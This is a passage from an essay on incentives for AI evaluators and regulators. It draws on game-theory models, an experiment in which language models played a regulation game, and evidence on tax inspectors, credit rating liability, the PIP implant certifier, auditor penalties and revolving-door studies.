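In one of the researchers' examples, c is 0.5 and b − v is 1.5. If all users adopt AI, diligence pays only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once all developers are safe, the reward runs out for the same reason as the bounty, and a diligent regulator loses 0.5. Regulators then become less diligent, developers cut corners, catching them becomes profitable again, and the cycle repeats.

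The researchers' other remedy is to let users see regulators' reputations and adopt AI only under a diligent one. A lax regulator then loses its funding, F, and the difference is

−c + Fx + x(1 − y)(b − v).

When all developers are safe, the last term disappears but Fx remains. With F at 4 and c at 0.5, a diligent regulator is 3.5 better off if every user behaves this way, and is still better off as long as more than one in eight do. Regulators now gain from preventing unsafe conduct as well as from catching it.

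If monitoring costs 5, however, a diligent regulator loses money even when every user is watching. The cost of good evaluation is therefore critical, and it is high for advanced AI. According to the journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), the mechanism still works only if regulation is not too expensive.

In this version of the game, users either check the regulator's reputation or stay away from AI, but real people often do neither. People who adopt AI without checking fund a lax regulator as much as a diligent one, so F works only through those who check. A hospital or a bank might ask who evaluated a model before buying it, but few individuals will. Alalawi and colleagues suggest registering models, so that customers know which evaluation belongs to which model, and having evaluators announce their planned tests in advance.

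Journalists could also spread the information. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models media outlets that monitor developers and tell users what they find, although the reputation at stake is the developer's. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and learn from experience. But regulation enters only as a fixed part of the payoffs, so the game can't show whether a regulator would stay diligent.

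Bova and colleagues warn that a rating system which favours auditors for exposing unsafe companies works like a bounty, especially if high ratings bring in lucrative work. An evaluator known for alarming reports could do little to build its reputation in a year when every developer behaved safely. Rating evaluators on the accuracy of their reports would avoid this problem.

### Language models play the same game

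In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game as user, developer and regulator. All three agents ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. Each received a description of the payoffs and played without communicating with the others, for either one round or ten.

In single games where adoption did not depend on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o agents playing users mostly refused to adopt AI. Making adoption depend on reputation led GPT-4o agents to cooperate more as users, developers and regulators, even when regulation was expensive. The same change led Mistral Large agents to cooperate less, even when regulation was cheap. Users stopped adopting AI, developers were unsafe and regulators were lax.

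The payoffs don't easily explain Mistral's result. In the riskier version of the game, a user who adopts AI only under a diligent regulator gains 4 if the developer is safe, loses 0.4 if it is unsafe, and loses nothing if the regulator is lax. Refusing would make sense only if the user thought the developer was more than ten times as likely to be unsafe as safe. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the agents picked up distrust of institutions from their training data.

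Buscemi and colleagues found that the two models' choices became more alike over ten rounds, but cooperation developed differently. GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral agents dipped and then recovered. When the researchers gave one agent a personality, such as by making the regulator strict or the user cautious, most games ended with no adoption, unsafe developers and lax regulators.

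These experiments are better evidence about two language models, both now well behind the best, than about regulators. But they give governments reason to be cautious about using AI agents to help design rules, since the choice of model could reverse the advice.

### A regulator that loses by doing nothing

In *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model a game in which the government is penalized for not regulating. AI companies generate true or false information, and users decide whether to rely on it. If the government doesn't regulate, it suffers a loss D as misinformation spreads and public trust erodes. Regulating has a direct benefit B and a cost C. Leaving aside a further gain when users adopt true information, the government regulates if B + D exceeds C.

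In one simulation, B was 6, C was 9 and D was 5. Every simulated regulator eventually became active, whereas the government would have stayed passive without D. Companies still produced false information, because honesty cost them 10 and the regulator's rewards and penalties together were worth only 3. Giving regulators a reason to act achieves little if the penalties they can impose are weak.

An inactive government suffers the whole loss D even if every company is honest, whereas a bounty shrinks when companies behave. D therefore keeps the government active, but it is also the least realistic part of the model. After a quiet year, the public can't easily tell a regulator that prevented harm from one that did nothing and was lucky. A real government would probably suffer this loss after a scandal, when it is too late to prevent the harm.

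### Discovery, visibility and an honest government

Vigilant incentives work in the model partly because the government always discovers what a low-quality auditor missed. Suppose instead that it discovers only a fraction d of misses. An auditor that never looks then keeps its payment with probability 1 − d, and high quality pays only if

g × d > 1.

A payment of 1.2 times the extra cost of good auditing is enough only if the government discovers more than 83 per cent of misses. If it discovers 5 per cent, the payment must exceed 20 times that cost, which is over $10 million per company for an evaluator that must spend an extra $500,000. Whether collusion is profitable likewise depends on the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of exposure. Re-testing stored models reduces the payment needed because it helps the government discover more misses.

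An honest auditor can also lose the payment through bad luck. In the model, a high-quality auditor keeps its money only 36 per cent of the time if companies are unsafe regardless. Bova and colleagues concede that few firms would want a business in which one missed detection could ruin them. A fair scheme would take the money back only when the auditor missed something that a competent evaluator with the same access should have caught.

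Companies must also be able to see how good their auditor is before they decide how safe to be. If they can't, one auditor's investment in quality won't change its clients' conduct, and the case against bounties weakens considerably. When a company would be unsafe regardless of the auditor's quality, choosing high quality adds 0.72 to the auditor's expected payment under a bounty (0.6 × 1.2) but only 0.43 under a vigilant incentive. It adds nothing under either scheme when the company would be safe regardless. The advantage of the vigilant incentive therefore comes entirely from companies that adjust their safety in response to the auditor's quality.

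AI developers can observe a lot about their evaluators because they provide the access and often know how long the tests will last and who will run them. But a developer may have made its main safety decisions months before it learns who the evaluator is, especially if a fund assigns evaluators at random. Publishing each evaluator's general methods and past accuracy would let developers anticipate good audits when making those decisions.

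Finally, the government has to be both honest and competent. It could save money by falsely accusing good auditors of misses, or overlook the failures of an auditor that was gentle with a favoured company. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model regulatory capture, and that the prize for being first to market could outweigh anything the government offers. They hope a company would find it hard to collude with many different auditors, but this is less reassuring when there are only a handful of capable evaluators.

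### Tax inspectors in Punjab

No government has tried either incentive on AI evaluators, but the Pakistani province of Punjab has paid tax inspectors for results. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) reports an experiment, run with the provincial government, that randomised bonuses across all 482 of the province's urban property tax units, each with an inspector, a clerk and a constable. Staff in 218 units could earn bonuses for two years, and many at least doubled their salaries.

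The researchers tested three schemes. The first gave the team 20 to 40 per cent of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past years. The second did the same but also added or subtracted about three quarters of base salary, depending on how accurately the team assessed properties and how satisfied taxpayers were. An independent survey measured both. In the third, senior officials divided bonuses using a broader set of criteria, including their own judgement.

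Revenue grew by about 41 per cent over the two years in units with bonuses and by about 28 per cent in units without them. The simplest scheme did best, with its units collecting roughly 14 per cent more than units without bonuses by the second year. That extra revenue more than covered the bonuses. The third scheme's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Bribes also rose. Surveyors asked owners what someone with a similar property would typically pay tax staff unofficially, because few people answered questions about their own bribes. The reported amount was about 32 per cent higher in units with bonuses. That estimate is imprecise, but owners also reported that bribes had become more frequent.

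Khan and colleagues explain both results with a bargaining model. Suppose an owner owes 1,000 rupees in tax, and evading all of it costs the owner 200 rupees in risk and the inspector 100 in risk and guilt. The inspector will accept any bribe above 100 and the owner will pay up to 800, so if they split the difference, the bribe is 450. If the inspector can keep 10 per cent of the tax he collects, he needs at least 200 to stay silent because he also gives up 100 in commission. The bribe then rises to 500, and the government still receives nothing.

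For another owner with the same bill, the risks of evasion might add up to 950 rupees. That leaves only 50 rupees for the owner and inspector to share, less than the 100-rupee incentive the inspector would lose by colluding, so this owner pays the full tax. Performance pay therefore ends collusion that was barely worthwhile and makes the rest more expensive.

The records fit this account. Most owners in units with bonuses paid no more tax than before. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that inspectors added to the rolls or revalued, about 83 more per unit than in ordinary units. More than half of the properties listed as new dated from before the experiment, and the inspectors reported little change in how hard they worked. They had apparently already known about many of these buildings and now had a reason to report them.

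Revalued properties were on average taxed the correct amount, whereas typical properties were taxed too little. The study found no general increase in overcharging, and appeals, whether or not they succeeded, involved at most 1.5 per cent of annual revenue. So paying for revenue did not lead to widespread false assessments, the usual fear about bounties. But anyone can measure a building and compare it with the tax roll, whereas an evaluator's impressions of a model are hard to check.

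The second scheme is the closest in the experiment to vigilant pay, since staff could lose bonus money for inaccurate work. Assessments didn't become more accurate, and may have become slightly less so. This is only weak evidence against vigilant incentives, because the scheme ranked whole teams using a survey of a sample of properties and put only their bonuses at risk, not their base salaries.

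The Punjab experiment also can't show whether bounties would run out. Property tax falls due every year, so inspectors always have revenue to collect, whereas an evaluator that deters unsafe conduct has nothing left to find. In the model of Bova and colleagues, auditors always report what they detect. The experiment does test that assumption, and in Punjab the bonus often only raised the bribe for not reporting.

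Inspectors there concentrated on valuable properties, probably because their reward grew with the tax. A fixed bounty would probably expose mainly small companies, because a large developer with more at stake could still pay an inspector more than the bounty to stay quiet.

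## Fines, lawsuits and loss of licence for auditors

If an audit costs $500,000 and misses a danger that does $500 million of damage, an auditor that has to return its fee loses a thousandth of what the victims lost. Most professions have heavier penalties. A regulator can fine the auditor, the people harmed can sue it, and the authority that licensed it can withdraw the licence.

Fines, lawsuits and loss of licence all require someone to act against the auditor. A regulator can usually impose a fine once it shows that the auditor broke a professional standard, even if nobody was harmed. To win a lawsuit, victims must prove that they were harmed and, in most cases, that a careful audit would have prevented the harm. Public regulators that miss the same danger are often immune from such suits. A licensing authority can revoke a licence even if nobody was harmed, but it may hesitate to shut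 down an auditor that the market needs.

Fines, lawsuits and loss of licence all deter auditors less the later they come. An auditor that expects to pay $10 million in twenty years can cover it by setting aside $3.8 million today at 5 per cent interest, and the managers who approved the audit will probably have left by then. An auditor also can't pay more than it owns, so raising a fine or award above that amount doesn't deter it further.

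### Rating agencies become easier to sue

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis. Credit rating agencies had long defended their ratings as opinions protected as free speech, so an investor had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the new law, an investor only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the bond it was rating properly. The law also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies.

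*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the law, using 26,625 ratings announced between January 2006 and May 2012. It found that, after allowing for differences in the companies' finances, the odds of a rating below investment grade, which marks a bond as risky, rose by 19 per cent. The odds of a false warning, meaning such a rating on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by 84 per cent.

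Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A bond's price fell by an average of 1.02 per cent around a downgrade before the law and 0.65 per cent afterwards. The reaction to upgrades did not change. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to a one-sided penalty. Investors may sue if a highly rated borrower defaults, but nobody sues over a low rating for a borrower who repays. Agencies therefore protect themselves by giving low ratings, which investors learn to discount.

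The law applied to all the agencies, so the study has no clean control group, and the economy was recovering at the same time. In the raw figures, ratings improved and false warnings fell from 45 to 39 per cent of ratings. The increase in false warnings appears only after the researchers adjust for the companies' stronger finances.

A comparison between industries is more convincing. After the law passed, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in the industries where Fitch was weakest and by 35 per cent elsewhere. The two older agencies had more business to lose from a damaged reputation where Fitch was still weak. If the law had simply corrected lenient ratings, the biggest change should have come where Fitch was strong, because Fitch's growth had made the older agencies more lenient. Ratings had also become stricter after the 2001 recession, but that change did not follow the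 same pattern across industries.

The study measures the harm from liability better than the benefit. None of the bonds rated investment grade defaulted within a year, before or after the law, so there were no rating errors of this kind for the law to prevent. Most of the ratings that failed badly in the crisis were of complex bundles of debt, which the study leaves out.

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, however, found in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* that ratings became more informative after the Act, except for highly complex assets. That exception is discouraging for AI, since a frontier model is harder to assess than an ordinary bond. Defensive ratings may also have hurt the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings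 cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

Another part of the law made the agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new bonds. Almost at once, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, the market for asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from pools of loans) froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those products. A handful of AI evaluators could block a liability rule in the same way. If a law required an outside report before each release and made the report's author liable for any error, the evaluators could all decline to write one, and the government would have to either stop releases or drop the liability.

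### When a false alarm is cheaper than a miss

Suppose an evaluator's warning delays a model's release at a cost of $50 million, and a dangerous model released without a warning does $250 million of harm on average. The public is better off with a warning if the model is more than 20 per cent likely to be dangerous.

If an evaluator would lose $100 million for a proven failure to warn about a dangerous model, and there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone could prove the failure, staying silent about a dangerous model costs it $50 million on average. If a warning costs it only the equivalent of $1 million in arguments with the developer, it will issue one whenever it puts the chance of danger above 2 per cent. Readers then can't tell from a warning whether the evaluator thinks the model is almost certainly dangerous or very probably safe.

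But unlike the rating agencies after 2010, AI evaluators also have a reason to be lenient. In an earlier example, an unwelcome report cost an evaluator $15 million in future access. An evaluator facing that loss will issue a warning only when the chance of danger is above 30 per cent, and the same $100 million penalty is too small. Before setting a penalty for misses, an overseer therefore needs to know what evaluators lose by issuing a warning.

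An overseer can discourage defensive reports by requiring auditors to provide the figures behind each verdict, so that a second evaluator can check them, and by penalising inflated results as well as missed dangers.

### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, went into liquidation in March 2010, so thousands of women sought compensation from its certifier. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also approved the implants' design, based on a file that named a medical gel as the filling. TÜV Rheinland did not open an implant to check its contents for either approval.

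TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. According to the facts in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the devices examined during that period.

PIP's purchase records would have shown that something was wrong. The company began using the unapproved gel in October 2002. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the three previous years. Staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the computer system but left the figures for the approved gel unchanged. They hid the unapproved gel itself only when they knew that an audit was coming.

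TÜV Rheinland maintained that the fraud was "undetectable", Medical Xpress (2018) reported. The French courts found that the auditors, who had checked the purchasing department from November 2004, should have noticed the mismatch and responded with an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld that view.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland and lost in two German courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the European Court of Justice what European law required of a certifier. According to the European court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. Once evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, however, they had to take all the steps necessary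 to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

An AI evaluator could face a similar test. Suppose a developer says that a filter screens every request to its model, but gives the evaluator server records showing that the filter handled no requests in March. An evaluator may not normally have to check every server record, but it would struggle to justify ignoring records that contradict the developer's claim.

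The French lawsuits show how slowly liability can work. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and awarded each claimant €3,000. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, after TÜV Rheinland had paid €5.8 million, which the women technically had to return, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*. The Cour de cassation annulled that reversal in 2018, according to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale.

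Meanwhile, in a case brought by another group of claimants, the Toulon court ordered provisional payments of €60 million to 20,000 women in January 2017, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017). The appeal court upheld the finding of liability in 2021. It accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 whose documents did not prove that they had received the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

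In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, but sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon. The appeal court in Aix had set the start of the certifier's liability too early, holding it responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. On the same day, the Cour de cassation found that a Paris court had chosen too late a date, September 2006, for the start of the certifier's duty to make surprise visits, because there had been earlier warning signs.

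Individual awards have since grown. Earlier in 2023, 13 victims won an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2026, the Spanish news agency EFE reported that the Toulon court had ordered final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, most of them British. That ruling came more than 21 years after the November 2004 audit at which the auditors should have spotted the missing gel. The women's lawyer expects more rulings over the following two years.

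PIP's victims had little prospect of full compensation from the bankrupt manufacturer, but its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, has been able to pay. That money was useful to victims whether or not it deterred other certifiers.

### Arthur Andersen and the auditor of FTX

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients were already leaving, and that August the firm stopped auditing companies listed in the United States. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but the ruling came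 too late to save the firm's business.

Andersen's collapse frightened other auditors, but it left only four large firms, which makes it harder for a government to close another. The charge that destroyed Andersen was for shredding documents, so a careless auditor that kept its files would not have faced that charge.

FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, was punished far more lightly. FTX was a crypto trading platform whose investors lost billions of dollars to fraud. According to the SEC (2024), Prager Metis falsely claimed that its two reports on FTX met professional standards. The SEC alleged that the firm had not adequately assessed whether it had the competence and resources for the job, and had not understood the risk created by FTX's ties to Alameda Research, a hedge fund controlled by FTX's chief executive.

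To settle the SEC's allegations, which it neither admitted nor denied, Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000, hire an outside consultant and accept restrictions on taking new clients. Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations* quotes the firm describing itself as a victim of fraud by FTX's managers. Even if investors had lost only $1 billion, the fine would have been less than a tenth of a cent for each dollar lost.

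The $1.95 million in the headline also covers a separate case that is at least as relevant to AI. The SEC alleged that Prager Metis's agreements for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations contained indemnification clauses, which generally make one party cover the other's losses. The SEC said this meant the firm was not independent of those clients. If an AI developer agreed to pay any damages awarded against its evaluator, the evaluator would have little to fear from a lawsuit and a strong reason to keep the developer happy.

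### Evaluators that could not pay for a disaster

Organisations that work on AI auditing are far smaller than TÜV Rheinland. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage launched to develop audit standards, was seeking $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Suppose an evaluator has $13 million, and a $1 million test would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The test would prevent $5 million of harm on average. But the evaluator can't lose more than its $13 million, so the test would reduce its own expected loss by only $6,500, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it almost no reason to spend $1 million on the test.

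Insurance can cover damages that an evaluator can't afford to pay. European law already required medical-device certifiers to carry liability insurance, unless the state took on their liability or did the inspections itself. An insurer that has to pay for an evaluator's mistakes has a reason to check the evaluator's methods and charge careless evaluators more. Without such checks, insurance would protect the evaluator from the loss that was supposed to make it careful.

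AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that developers carry compulsory liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk have their own money at stake. It cites UL, an American product-testing laboratory that earned its authority while it answered to insurers who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay UL, but the buyers of their products are usually the people at risk, so customers demand serious tests. Much of the harm from AI, however, could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

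UL's insurers could also learn from many small fires, but AI insurers would have few past disasters to base prices on. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once.

How much insurance an evaluator needs depends on whether liability is strict or based on negligence. Under strict liability, the evaluator would pay whenever a danger it missed caused harm, while under negligence it would pay only if it had also failed to take reasonable care.

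The evaluator described earlier, which runs forty attempts, has a 13 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If one model in ten is dangerous and one missed danger in twenty leads to $1 billion in damages, its expected damages under strict liability are about $640,000 per audit, more than the $500,000 the audit itself might cost. Running eighty attempts cuts the chance of a miss to under 2 per cent and the expected damages to about $80,000. At $5,000 per attempt, the extra forty cost $200,000 and reduce expected damages by about $560,000, so a fully insured evaluator whose premium reflected the risk would run them. Under negligence, if courts regard forty attempts as reasonable, the evaluator has no such reason to run more.

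That is an advantage of strict liability, but it also gives evaluators a stronger incentive to write defensive reports. A careful evaluator can still miss a danger through bad luck, and the only certain way to avoid liability for a miss is to call every model dangerous. Under a negligence rule, an evaluator that has done its work properly can report that a model seems safe without fear of liability.

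It therefore seems better to reserve strict liability for the developer, which controls the model and earns the profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers' liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents should be strict, limited in amount and exclusive. If "exclusive" means what it does in nuclear law, where victims can claim only from the plant's operator, an auditor would owe them nothing after such an accident. The threat of a fine or the loss of its licence would then have to deter the auditor from doing poor work.

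Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith. An auditor would qualify only by following established best practice, and the protection must not create situations in which nobody is liable. In the hospital case, an evaluator that saw no break-ins would stay protected if the model later attacked a hospital, provided it had run all forty attempts, stored its logs and reported every result, but an evaluator that deleted the records of six break-ins would lose its protection. The protection should also cover a careful warning that turns out to be wrong, because otherwise evaluators might soften their findings for fear of being sued by the developer.

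The rules for a safe harbour can become outdated because best practice in AI testing changes quickly. If they still specify forty attempts when a newer technique finds twice as many dangers, evaluators will be legally safest using the old technique. The Institute for Law & AI makes a related objection to safe harbours for AI companies, that nobody yet knows how large the risks are or how well the precautions work. That objection is weaker for auditors as long as the developer remains liable.

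Losing a licence can hurt an evaluator that has no money to pay a fine, but because there are so few evaluators, the overseer may need a narrower penalty. Dodd-Frank lets the SEC suspend a rating agency for one class of securities while it continues to rate others. An AI overseer could likewise bar an evaluator from testing for biological weapons risks after a serious failure in that area, but let it continue testing for hacking risks.

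## Job prospects of regulators and auditors

Fines and lawsuits fall mostly on organisations. Individual regulators and auditors may care more about their next job, which could well be at a company they have checked. Such moves, known as the revolving door, are common. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had at least one person in these jobs who had worked for an American federal agency. They also cite a study of 55 people who reviewed cancer drugs for the Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010, of whom 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies.

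Explicit deals sometimes come to light. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, was sentenced to nine months in jail for inflating the price of an aircraft contract with Boeing, which later employed her. Usually there is no evidence of a deal, and there may not have been one. Researchers therefore compare many decisions by officials who later joined the industry with decisions by those who didn't.

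### Leniency or toughness

Companies may hire former officials for their influence over old colleagues or for their skill at the work. Officials have a reason to be lenient if companies want influence or prefer people who were kind to them. If companies want skill, officials have a reason to show it by bringing tough, well-argued cases.

Suppose the evaluator in the hospital case wants a job with the developer that would be worth $600,000 to her, and has a 20 per cent chance of getting it. If moving the six break-ins to an appendix would raise that chance to 30 per cent, being lenient has an expected value to her of $60,000. But if the developer's security team is looking for people who can find break-ins, and a clear report would raise the chance to 40 per cent, being honest has an expected value of $120,000. Wanting the job can therefore make her audit better or worse, depending on what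 the developer rewards.

Officials who expect companies to pay for their knowledge of the rules also have a reason to make the rules complicated. An agency that wrote long rules and enforced them strictly would look diligent, even if simpler rules would protect the public just as well.

### Lawyers at the SEC

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 per cent of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31 per cent had left for private law firms and 11 per cent had gone elsewhere. Since 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement, the researchers couldn't judge the lawyers by how often they won. They looked instead at the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the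 SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

SEC lawyers who later joined private firms obtained larger damages in cases that involved damages, but their other results were similar to their colleagues'. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation in this work had obtained 28 per cent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

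However, some outcomes were weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when they joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Connections are probably worth more in both situations, so one would expect leniency in roughly these cases.

The best lawyers may both win more cases and get more job offers, without the prospect of a job making anyone try harder. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and they point out that the public gets tough enforcement either way. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have advised against filing, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of those it investigated but never charged.

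### Patent examiners and their future employers

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications. Examiners typically earn $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

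Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers than to other firms, or roughly 8 to 12 more per hundred applications. Differences in how generous examiners are, or in how strong firms' applications are, don't explain the gap, because the comparison can be made within one examiner's record and one firm's record. Examiners also couldn't pick easy applications from a favourite firm, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field.

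An examiner might still have granted a firm's patents and gone to work there because they liked the firm or had come to respect it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation in several ways. Examiners also granted about five more patents per hundred applications to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped for a job. The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old college, while those who stayed at the office were not. An examiner chooses a college long before seeing any application, so good applications can't have caused that preference.

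The additional patents also seem to have been of lower quality. Citations from later patents are a common measure of quality, and patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer of them.

This is strong evidence of favouritism, which can occur without anyone having promised a job. The first page of each official letter to the firm shows the examiner's name, so an examiner who expects to apply there one day knows the firm will remember who refused its clients.

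### Bank supervisors and heads of agencies

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and more people also joined the regulators. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer supervisors should have left at such times.

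That fits the idea that banks hire officials for the skills they learned as regulators, but it is weak evidence about how any individual behaved. When regulators issue many orders, banks need people who understand them, and they might still hire the most lenient supervisors. Lucca and colleagues call their test somewhat naive and say it can't rule out distortions in particular decisions. The CVs are more informative about turnover. About 88 per cent of regulators who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and the better educated left sooner.

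Federal agencies also tend to be stricter under heads who come from the private sector and return to it. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) studied the heads of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022, and counted them as revolving if they had worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after the post. According to an earlier draft, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), agencies under revolving heads took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year, and the penalties were worth several times as much. Their rules were also 45 to 60 per cent more likely to be more complex than average, depending on the measure.

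These comparisons account for lasting differences between agencies and for changes from year to year, but they can't show that the hope of a company job made the heads stricter. A president who wants more enforcement may choose a head who knows the industry. Total penalties can also depend on a few enormous settlements of cases that began under a predecessor. And a count of complicated rules doesn't show whether the head who issued them was improving safety or raising the price of his own advice.

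### Why the answers differ

SEC lawyers who leave usually join defence firms, not the companies they prosecuted, and tough enforcement may even bring those firms more clients. Patent examiners, by contrast, go to work for the firms whose applications they examine, and those firms gain directly from favourable decisions. AI evaluators who join developers are in the same position as patent examiners.

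In a study cited by Emery and Faccio, Elisabeth Kempf tracked 245 credit rating analysts at Moody's. Investment banks generally preferred to hire accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. An ambitious analyst would therefore do best to be accurate in general but lenient towards the bank where they wanted to work.

What other people can see also matters. The damages in a court case are public, and any law firm can find out who won them. A patent that should have been refused goes unnoticed for years, perhaps forever. Supervisors at the patent office have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp.

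Federal prosecutors work both in public trials and in private negotiations. In *From Prosecutor to Partner*, Miller and Curry (2026) examined cases against 1,588 corporate defendants in 16 districts. Of the 1,053 prosecutors who handled these cases, 460 later entered private practice. The study counted an outcome as lenient if the company avoided both a guilty plea and a trial, for example through an agreement not to prosecute. The likelihood of a lenient outcome was 30 per cent overall and 37 per cent when the prosecutor later entered private practice. Most of the difference came from agreements not to prosecute, and the pattern was clearest when a large law firm represented the company.

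Prosecutors had a considerable financial incentive to join a top firm. A prosecutor with ten years' experience earned at most about $190,000, while partners who owned a share of a top firm earned about $1.9 million. Miller and Curry don't claim that the prospect of such a job caused the leniency, because prosecutors' offices don't assign cases at random. Some prosecutors may think that companies deserve a second chance, and feel comfortable at a firm where others agree.

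These results are compatible with the findings about the SEC, because the same lawyer could be lenient in deciding whether to bring a case and still fight hard once it is public. For an AI evaluator, a published report with her name on it is like a public trial. Her less visible decisions come earlier, when she chooses which dangers to test for, how many attempts to run, and whether to spend another week on an odd result. An overseer who reads only the reports would see the work that evaluators have most reason to do well.

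### Salaries that stop just below the limit

Cooling-off rules restrict what officials may do for some time after they leave government. American federal law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for one year, and from representing or advising foreign entities. These officials may still take a job in the industry and give advice behind the scenes. In 2021, officials counted as senior if their basic pay was at least $172,400.

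*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used that threshold to study officials who were still in government. In the records of 22 million federal employees, it found 33 agencies where salaries were clustered just below the threshold. If nobody cared about the restriction, salaries should be spread fairly smoothly around the threshold. The paper estimates that 49 per cent of staff in those agencies responded to the limit, giving up an average of $6,400 a year, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary, to stay under it. Near the threshold, they accepted fewer promotions and slower raises.

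SEC staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, and their salaries began to cluster only after the exemption ended. The restriction therefore seems to have caused the clustering, rather than some peculiarity of the pay scale.

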